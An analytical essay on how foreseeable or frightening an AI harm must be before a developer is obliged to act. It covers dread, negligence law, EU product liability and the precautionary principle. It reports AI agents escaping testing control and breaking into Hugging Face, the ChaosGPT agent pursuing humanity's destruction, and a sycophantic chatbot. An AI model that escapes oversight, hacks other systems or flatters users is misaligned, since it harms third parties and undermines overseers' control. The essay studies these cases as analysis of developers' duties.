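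The first step is partly right. Asking a company's staff what they would most hate to have caused is a quick way to find out what they care about. But many people want humanity to survive and are still not moved by talk of its extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most. Jonas expected something like this. According to Ferguson's *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025), Jonas thought we had a duty to summon up fear of distant harms "by an effort of reason and imagination", because it wouldn't come by itself. That concession weakens the case for relying on fear. If people must work out that a harm is serious before they fear it, their reasoning identifies the danger, and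 the fear only helps to motivate them.

The second step holds for human extinction and for publishing a model's weights, but not for most of the harms on a developer's list. Any death is irreversible for the person who dies, but a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

Jonas overstates the third. He thought that uncertainty about technology could never be resolved, but a developer can often find out within days whether a model can exploit a particular kind of software flaw. Tests can stop being informative, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4.6. But where they still work, a developer that relies on its imagination instead is ignoring evidence it could have.

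The last two steps are harder to dismiss. If a model had a 1% chance of ending human life, a 99% chance that it would be a useful product would not justify releasing it. The bad forecast should get more weight there because so much more is at stake. But Jonas goes further. Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that for Jonas a worst case only has to be possible, and its probability is not decisive. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle, whose measures change as scientists learn more. People can imagine a possible catastrophe from almost any advanced model, so a rule that needs only a possibility would treat safe and dangerous models alike. The rule also offers no way to choose when either choice could lead to catastrophe, for instance when a pause might let a more reckless competitor get ahead.

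Jonas's argument also doesn't justify a dread threshold because he never claims that the strength of a fear measures how much the harm matters. He writes that "what is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared," and he calls fear a useful "first word" in the search for what is good, not the last. His argument supports paying special attention to severe and irreversible harms, whether or not they frighten anyone.

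### Probability neglect

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the main problem with dread in his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*. When an outcome provokes strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. People almost ignored the probability, and the typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. They took much more account of it when the threat was losing $20, for which the answers were $1 and $18.

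This would make it hard for a developer to get back below a dread threshold. Suppose a developer suspects that its model could help someone make a pathogen, and it adds safeguards that cut the chance a hundredfold. A pandemic is just as frightening to imagine as before, so the dread and the duty to act hardly change. A developer has less reason to reduce a risk if doing so barely affects its duty.

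Acting on dread can also kill people. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year. In 2006 he put the toll over twelve months at about 1,500, roughly six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Jenny Su and colleagues challenged this in 2009. They doubted that Americans had driven much more than the existing trend would predict, and they found that fatal crashes had risen mainly in the Northeast, perhaps because people near the attacks were driving under stress. In the same year, Garrick Blalock and colleagues put the toll even higher than Gigerenzer had, at up to 2,300 deaths. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied to the critics in 2012 with state-by-state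 data showing that road deaths rose more where driving had risen more.

Fear of flying probably caused deaths, but nobody knows how many. The travellers were less foolish than the story suggests, since nobody could be sure in October 2001 that the hijackings were over. Their mistake was to consider the danger of flying but not the danger of the alternative. A developer that withdraws a frightening model should ask what its customers will use instead, and how dangerous that is.

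### What death counts leave out

Defenders of dread reply that experts who count only expected deaths leave out other things that matter. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, rejects the idea that lay judgements of risk are simply irrational, because laypeople also consider the potential for catastrophe, whether anyone can control the hazard, and threats to future generations. An accident that kills 10,000 people in one town destroys families, schools and hospitals together, which 10,000 separate accidents across a country would not. Consent matters too, because a skier chooses the risk of skiing, while someone who has never used an AI model has not agreed to the risk of a pandemic that one helped to start.

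The nuclear results in *Rating the Risks* partly support this reply. The possibility of disaster explained much or all of the gap between the public's ratings of nuclear power and its annual deaths, so people were responding to a real feature of the technology. But when asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. That figure excluded later cancer deaths, and reviewers in 1978 criticised the study for understating its uncertainty. Even so, people who correctly saw that a disaster was possible seem to have greatly exaggerated its size.

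The defenders are right about what matters, but a developer can ask about those things directly. It can ask how many people a failure would harm at once, whether they agreed to the risk, and whether anyone could reverse the damage, though none of these questions is about how likely the harm is. Someone who reports only a level of dread mixes the answers together with their general attitude to technology.

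### A menacing agent and a flattering chatbot

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the goal of destroying humanity, and named it ChaosGPT. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, posted about a Soviet nuclear bomb on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI model, which refused. It had no realistic way to hurt anybody. The over-flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released two years later was friendly, and the users who tested it liked it. The five dread scales that Carbone and colleagues used give very different pictures of the two:

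| Dread scale | ChaosGPT | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The agent seems to act by itself | Users can close the app |
| Number of people at risk | Everyone, if it succeeded | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Terror | High | Almost none |
| Fatality | Certain, if it succeeded | Rare |
| Choice | Nobody at risk agreed to it | Users choose to talk to it |

The chatbot scores high only on the number of people at risk. Under a dread threshold, OpenAI would therefore have to act on ChaosGPT but probably not on the chatbot.

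Letting dread decide could lead a developer to neglect the greater danger, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an agent like ChaosGPT has one chance in 100 million of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01. Suppose also that a flattering chatbot has 100 million users and that, over a year, one in a million of them dies because it encouraged a delusion or told them to stop taking medication. That is 100 deaths, spread across many countries and hard to trace to their cause. If the agent then gets a much more capable model, and its chance of killing a million people rises to one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths becomes 1,000. The agent is now the more urgent problem, though it may be no more frightening than before.

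OpenAI paused parts of its work on its Astra model in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, the technology executive Dan Shipper described real concern among researchers, because the problem had apparently lasted longer and spread further than they first thought. The break-in was alarming from the start, and the new information was about how often such incidents had been happening. People who worry about capable agents tend to look for this kind of change in the evidence.

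The public does fear some slow, undramatic harms from AI, but journalists and politicians have been discussing these harms for years. In Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025), 49.2% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, more than the 43.4% who feared a nuclear accident. The University of Zurich reported the same year that the more than 10,000 participants in its experiments worried more about AI's present harms than about future catastrophes. A developer's suspicion usually comes earlier, when nobody has named the problem and the product is pleasant to use. Jonas saw this difficulty too. He thought the gradual exhaustion and pollution of the planet would be harder to prevent than nuclear war, and he wanted people to imagine its victims precisely because they did not fear it.

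### What dread is good for

Dread is most useful for deciding where to look first. It roughly ranks harms by severity, and a developer with limited time should start by testing for the worst ones. A frightening possibility can therefore oblige a developer to record and investigate it even when there is very little evidence for it. The developer should also make a point of listing slow harms, since staff who only write down what scares them will leave many out.

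Dread provides no estimate of how likely any of these harms is, so it cannot by itself justify withdrawing a model or pausing work for months. That estimate has to come from tests, records of the model's behaviour and past incidents. It would help to have one group judge how bad each harm would be and another use the test results to judge how likely it is. Otherwise, the people who find a harm most frightening may overestimate its probability, and those who enjoy using the model may underestimate it.

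## How foreseeable must a harm be before negligence law requires action?

Negligence law lets people claim compensation from someone who injured them through carelessness. Unlike a dread threshold, it takes account of how likely the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. The specific-foreseeability threshold comes from negligence law, but judges apply it less strictly than its name suggests. They have held defendants responsible for accidents that nobody could have predicted in detail, and for ignoring risks that were real but very small.

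### The four parts of a negligence claim

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, imagines an AI agent that runs a home's thermostats and kitchen appliances. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove, something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns. To win compensation from the developer, the resident would have to prove four things:

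1. Duty: the developer had an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people like the resident.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. Causation: the fire would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them was close enough to make the developer responsible. Lawyers call this close connection "proximate cause".
4. Damage: the resident suffered a real injury.

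Foreseeability can affect three elements of a negligence claim, which are duty, breach and proximate cause. In some American states, a judge considers whether the injury was foreseeable when deciding whether the developer had a duty, and can dismiss the claim if there was none. Otherwise, a jury usually decides whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen enough danger to take a precaution. Foreseeability also matters to proximate cause, where it spares people from paying for freak consequences. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, recommends that judges leave foreseeability to juries and not consider it when deciding duty, but not every state has agreed.

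Because of the fourth part, a developer that ignores serious doubts about a model owes no compensation if the model turns out to be harmless. Nobody could have sued Clifford's shipowner for negligence after a safe voyage. Courts therefore usually rule on what a developer should have done only after somebody has been hurt, so the developer has to work out in advance what a court would expect.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

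Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have foreseen a lamp burning a child, even though nobody had expected an explosion.

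The injured man in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) lost his claim. A lid made of asbestos cement slid into a vat of very hot molten chemicals, which erupted over him a minute or two later. His employer could have foreseen that a falling lid might splash someone. But nobody then knew that the lid would react with the heat and cause an eruption, and the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from the splash. The judges in the Edinburgh case had described the harm broadly, as burns from a lamp. If the Court of Appeal had likewise described it as burns from the vat, the man would probably have won.

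A court would face the same choice with the stove fire. Suppose the agent turned the stove on because it misread a calendar entry about an early breakfast.

| How specific | Description of the harm | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | An agent that controls appliances injures someone | Yes, almost always |
| Middle | The agent turns on a stove when nobody is in the kitchen and starts a fire | Yes, if it had thought about what stoves do |
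| Narrow | The agent misreads a calendar entry, preheats the stove at 3 a.m. and sets light to a tea towel | No |

The resident's lawyers would argue for the broad description and the developer's for the narrow one, as Abungu expects both sides to do in real cases. Abungu also cites a warning by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues that nobody knows how courts will settle such arguments. Two judges could disagree about whether the same accident was foreseeable.

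A court could choose between the descriptions by asking what precaution the developer left out. The developer could have made the agent ask for confirmation before turning on anything that gets hot. That would have prevented the fire whatever the reason for the agent's mistake, so the description that includes the calendar entry is too narrow. The broad description is too broad because the only precaution a developer could infer from it is not selling the agent. The middle description is specific enough for the developer to know what to do, which is all a duty to act requires.

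Legal scholars mostly favour a similar standard. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch thinks it enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. The California Supreme Court already takes a broad view of duty. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, and a man died when his pickup left the road and hit the truck. The court held it was enough that vehicles parked beside a freeway can foreseeably lead to collisions, whether or not that particular crash was foreseeable.

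### Small risks and cheap precautions

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, who could have called for help, had been ashore for 21 hours. When the case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, reached Judge Learned Hand in 1947, he expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

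B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss that the accident would cause. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of breaking into another company's systems and causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss by $4 million, so the developer would be careless not to install it. A second system would cost another $3 million and cut the chance to 0.1%. That would reduce the expected loss by only $0.5 million, so the developer could reasonably do without it.

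For a new kind of model, nobody knows P with close to this precision. Hand conceded in a 1949 case that, of the three quantities, only the burden could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. Judges usually instruct juries on "reasonable care" instead of his formula. The formula still helps a developer see why its duty changes as evidence comes in. If a test shows that the model has tried to leave its test environment, P rises, and precautions that were too burdensome to require the week before may become obligatory.

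Matching competitors' precautions is not a complete defence to negligence, as Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of bad weather, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tugs did at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, because a receiver was cheap and an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend poor monitoring just by showing that its rivals' monitoring was equally poor. Custom still counts as evidence, and a developer that does less than its rivals, or less than its own published policy, will find it harder to convince a jury that it was careful.

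Courts had more difficulty with small risks, until an oil spill in Sydney Harbour led them to a rule. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* let a large quantity of furnace oil escape into the water. The oil drifted under a wharf where men were welding and caught fire about two days later. The wharf's owner sued and lost because, on the evidence presented, nobody could have been expected to know that furnace oil would burn on water. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire then sued with different evidence, and the trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have realised that a fire was possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances.

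In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled for the shipowners. It held that a reasonable person may ignore a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, because stopping the leak would have cost nothing and letting the oil escape was illegal and wasteful. The judges contrasted this with the case of a cricket club whose players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years before one struck a woman in the road. The club had not been careless, because the risk was tiny and removing it would have meant building a much higher fence or giving up cricket there.

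The two *Wagon Mound* cases also show how much a finding of foreseeability depends on who is suing. The wharf's owner employed the welders, so it had no reason to look hard for evidence that oil burns on water. Proving that a fire was foreseeable would have shown that its own men were careless to keep welding above the oil, and under New South Wales law at the time that would have defeated its claim.

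The second ruling means that AI developers must take precautions even against unlikely harms when the precautions require very little effort. For example, an engineer might need a day to check the logs of a test environment for signs that a model has escaped. But the risk still has to be one that a reasonable person would think of and would not dismiss as far-fetched. A tester who finds a model "slightly off" has not identified such a risk, so unease would have to count in a negligence case in some other way.

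### What a developer should have known

Negligence covers dangers that the developer knew about and those it should have known about. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by staying ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American product liability case, asbestos manufacturers had failed to warn an insulation worker about the danger of their products. The court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with the research, and test it.

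A rule like this can turn unease into a duty to investigate. Fraud and property law have long had a similar rule, called inquiry notice, which treats someone who learns enough to make a reasonable person investigate as knowing what the investigation would have found. A user injured by the over-flattering GPT-4o update could argue that a reasonable developer would have connected its testers' unease with its staff's existing worries about sycophancy and run a test. The testers' comments would help to show that OpenAI should have looked further, though they would not prove that the testers had foreseen the harm.

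The argument works only if the user can also show what the test would have found. If the developer ran the test, its records may contain the answer, but otherwise the user has to reconstruct it years later, with less access to the model and no test results. So a developer that tests less foresees less and may also be harder to sue.

The size of this incentive depends on how often courts find that a developer should have known about a flaw. In another invented example, a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $10 million to fix. If not fixed, the flaw would have a 20% chance of causing $500 million of harm. Testing, and fixing the flaw if the test finds it, costs $2 million on average and prevents $10 million of expected harm (10% × 20% × $500 million), so the developer ought to test. But if victims of an untested model would win only one case in ten,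 skipping the test costs the developer $1 million in expected compensation. Testing saves the developer money only if victims would win more than one case in five.

The true incentive could be worse than this. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it loses less in the largest disasters than everyone else does. Internal analyses can also hurt a company in court. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a car maker had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, and found that they tended to punish the company for doing the analysis. But developers also test models for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as making them useful to customers. Nobody has measured how many tests developers have skipped because they feared the results.

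### Three proposals for changing the law

Abungu concentrates on the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. In states where duty still depends heavily on foreseeability, Abungu would have courts accept as a general rule that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). A developer could then no longer get a case dismissed because its agent had made a new kind of mistake. Abungu would not change the law where it already favours injured people, and juries would still examine the details of breach and proximate cause.

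The justification is that developers choose designs that are accurate and efficient but hard to understand, which it calls "abstraction choices", so they shouldn't be able to use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse. This exaggerates how much choice they have, since nobody knows how to build an easily understood model with the abilities of today's best ones. But a developer can still choose whether to sell a model it cannot predict, and it seems fairer for the seller to pay than the person the model injures. More seriously, Abungu's rule barely changes the incentive to stay ignorant, because the injured person would still have to prove breach, and a developer that had run few tests could still reply that it had no reason to expect trouble. The rule also covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose servers an agent had broken into.

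Rane's argument in *The Foreseeability Paradox* starts with developers' incentives. AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so ordinary users can't be expected to foresee the failures, and the developers who could discover them have the least reason to try. Rane proposes that regulators require tests before consumers use a system and require developers to publish the results. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with good evidence, such as a published analysis of the model's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others could check.

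A developer that had investigated its model would then be better off in court than one that had not, as it should be. But the conditions are hard to meet for a general-purpose model. People use such models for almost everything, so it is unclear what a representative sample would contain. Publishing a full account of what a model can do with computer viruses would also help criminals. The presumption against risky uses could itself do harm. A hospital that refuses to use a good diagnostic model because its mistakes could hurt patients may hurt more of them by relying on doctors alone.

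In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence against scholars who prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Ramakrishnan favors negligence partly because it takes better account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer, but would add a "malfunction doctrine". Under this doctrine, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

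English courts have reasoned in much the same way since *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows if people are careful with them. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI because nobody yet knows how often a carefully built model will misbehave. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may assume that it was preventable, and could punish a developer that took every available precaution. The doctrine also suits dramatic misconduct better than quiet faults. An agent that hacks a hospital has plainly done something criminal, but it is less obvious that a chatbot does anything criminal by agreeing with everybody.

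Ramakrishnan doesn't expect any liability rule to be enough. The threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, when everyone else depends on them to do both. The article therefore calls for regulation before release, in which government bodies or neutral experts would make sure developers were looking for risks properly. This is the most convincing of the remedies, because a regulator can demand a test without waiting for an injury or proving what the test would have shown. But it needs a legislature to act, and the required tests may miss new risks. Until such rules exist, courts could at least adopt Rane's idea of giving developers credit for having looked for risks.

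### California's case against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to one of the largest cases about an AI developer's conduct, although it is not a negligence case. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which protects rights that the community shares. The complaint's claims are allegations, which OpenAI disputes, and the case was still at its earliest stage in early December.

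The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, although it had told the public that it kept them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

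Bonta describes the harm broadly, as a cyberattack by models with advanced hacking abilities. In a negligence case, OpenAI could describe it narrowly, as a coordinated break-in by hundreds of agents through a flaw nobody knew about. As with the stove, the broader description seems right, because better isolation and monitoring would have reduced the danger whichever flaw the agents found and whichever company they attacked.

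OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the complaint also uses those warnings against it. It is reasonable to expect a company that predicts a danger to guard against it. But lawyers at other developers may conclude that their employers should stop publishing such predictions.

The number of incidents could matter more than the warnings. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The figures do not show how serious the others were or how many came before July. If many did, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the attack was a surprise. If most came afterwards, they would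 be more relevant to whether the company has fixed the problem.

California wants court orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. To obtain these remedies, the state does not have to find an injured person and prove what caused the injury, as it would in a negligence claim. A nuisance case also lets a court order changes before another incident occurs, rather than only award compensation afterward.

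Knowledge matters in nuisance law too. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. That may be why the complaint stresses what OpenAI knew. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, California Attorney General Bonta stated a principle that could also come from negligence law: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place."

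OpenAI replied that it takes misalignment seriously and is working with the attorney general's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. A spokesperson also told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That resembles the tug owner's defence in *The T.J. Hooper* and has the same problem. If every major developer has identified the challenge, a reasonable developer should have expected it.

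Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit concerns ChatGPT's safety for the public, not the testing of unreleased models, so its outcome may clarify what a developer owes its own users more than what it owes a company like Hugging Face.

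### Duties after a product is on sale

A developer may first become suspicious of a model when millions of people are already using it. American law often requires manufacturers to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law sets four conditions for this duty: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't already know about the risk; it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

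The middle two conditions can be difficult to meet for a company that sold lawnmowers 20 years ago, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can meet them easily because it can show every user a message within hours. The dispute will therefore usually be about how much the developer knew and how serious the risk was.

According to the same summary, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or regulator required the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. California goes further and lets a jury decide that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired the product. Courts have been reluctant to order recalls partly because tracing and collecting old products is expensive. That reason hardly applies to a model on the developer's own servers, as OpenAI showed when it quickly reversed its GPT-4o update,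 but it applies fully to a model whose weights are public.

It is unsettled in American law whether an AI model counts as a product, although Abungu finds courts increasingly open to the idea. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* treat AI providers as manufacturers, but exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

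Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so a developer cannot avoid liability by failing to look for defects. At least for the harms it covers, the directive addresses the incentive problem more directly than any of the three American proposals.

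According to the European Parliament's summary, claimants can also ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it as required, the court must presume the product was defective. The same presumption applies when an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, which is close to what Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence law.

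The directive also creates something like a continuing duty to act. Manufacturers usually are not liable for defects that arise after a product leaves their hands. But a company that can still supply updates still controls the product, and Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a faulty or missing security update can then make the company liable. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw in a released model and does nothing cannot defend itself by arguing that the model met the standards that applied when it was released.

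The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses them. Some countries are also late in adopting the directive. Each must write it into national law by 9 December, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive against a private company.

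A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue developers for carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the argument over liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes a debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a company has put anything on the market. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

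## What does the precautionary principle ask for when evidence is thin?

Negligence law usually applies to a developer after someone has been hurt, and the injured person has to prove the case. A precautionary principle is supposed to apply earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of why people wanted one. By the time scientists had established the link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The usual summary, "better safe than sorry", doesn't tell a developer what to do about a model with two odd test results. Lawyers and philosophers have written many versions that are more precise, and these require very different things.

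### Three blanks to fill in

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that the versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each specifies how bad a possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what someone must then do. Governments agreed on one version, Principle 15, at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote another, the Wingspread statement, in Wisconsin in 1998. The European Commission explained its own approach in a communication in 2000.

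| Version | How bad is the harm? | How much evidence? | What remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and examine all the alternatives |
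| Commission | Effects that may be incompatible with the EU's chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Choose a proportionate response, which may be to do nothing, after weighing costs and benefits, and review it as evidence arrives |

The Rio Declaration only rules out lack of proof as a reason for inaction, so a government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much. Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions of the principle trivial because, in his view, everyone already accepts that absolute proof is unnecessary. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites many cases in the history of regulation in which there was some evidence of harm and people argued against acting because nobody had proved the link beyond dispute.

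The Wingspread Statement is much more demanding than the European Commission's version of the principle, because it applies to any harm and requires action. The Commission's version requires a minimum of evidence, and even then officials may decide that doing nothing is the best response.

An AI developer could adopt a weak or a strong version:

- **Weak:** if a model might cause serious or irreversible harm, the developer may not use the lack of proof as a reason to postpone cost-effective safeguards.
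- **Strong:** if a model might cause serious harm, the developer may not release it or keep using it until the developer has shown that it is safe.

Suppose a model has completed three of the five steps in a simulated attack on a power grid. Under the weak version, the developer can't put off affordable monitoring just because the model failed to finish, but it can still release the model. Under the strong version, the developer must withhold the model until it has shown that the model can't complete the other two steps, even with better instructions or tools. The "cannot rule out" standard in some companies' frameworks is milder than the strong version, because an ability the company can't rule out triggers safeguards but not necessarily a ban.

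In the economist Alan Randall's general form of the principle, when the evidence of a threat is stronger than some level E and the threat is worse than some level T, the remedy should go beyond some level R. Randall adds that a good remedy both protects people and produces more evidence, and that the more evidence it is likely to produce, the less we should need before using it. So a developer needs hardly any evidence to justify another test of the power-grid model, but a lot to justify withdrawing it from customers, because withdrawal, although it protects people, may teach the developer little about the model.

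### The bar on purely hypothetical risk

The leading European case on how much evidence the precautionary principle requires concerned antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers had long given animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Many scientists suspected that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that doctors could no longer rely on related drugs. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four of these feed additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

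The Council had no proof that virginiamycin endangered public health. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, a Danish laboratory warned that resistance could spread but acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Pfizer sued, arguing that the Council was pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

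In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the Council did not need to show conclusively that the risk was real or how serious its effects would be, but could not base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reproduces the court's press release, which says that a risk entails some probability of harm and that authorities cannot aim for zero risk. The standard still applies, and Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), a law firm's note on pesticides, restates it in almost the same words and adds that nobody can prove the absence of all risk.

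The Council had enough evidence because it could describe a route from the feed to the patient and support it with three scientific studies. A new Danish experiment on live rats gave further evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people. The World Health Organization and other expert bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop the practice, at once or gradually. Resistance is also virtually irreversible once it has spread. Nobody knew how often the harm would occur, and the court did not require an estimate. On the ladder of evidence for AI models, the Council had a specific harm scenario with some experimental support, but no incident.

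A second manufacturer, Alpharma, lost a similar case over the antibiotic bacitracin zinc. The Council had not asked the scientific committee about that drug, but the court let the Council rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics, including those of the same class. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could restrict a new model because of test results from a closely related one.

A tester's bare unease would fail the court's test because the tester has not named a harm, described how the model would cause it or offered anything that other people can check. But if developers scored their testers' hunches and found that the scores predicted flattery as well as nurses' worry predicts transfers to intensive care, a high score would be evidence of flattery rather than conjecture.

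The *Pfizer* case was about what a government may impose on a company, whereas a developer can hold back its own model without permission. But if the evidence is too thin for a regulator to order a pause, it is hard to argue that the developer had a duty to pause. However, the court required as thorough a scientific assessment as possible before any ban, and even a suspicion is a good reason to start one.

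The court also required officials who reject their experts' opinion to give reasons of a comparable scientific level. Developers would do well to require any manager who overrides the testers, whether to launch a model or to block it, to give reasons as detailed as theirs.

### Can a strong version forbid every option?

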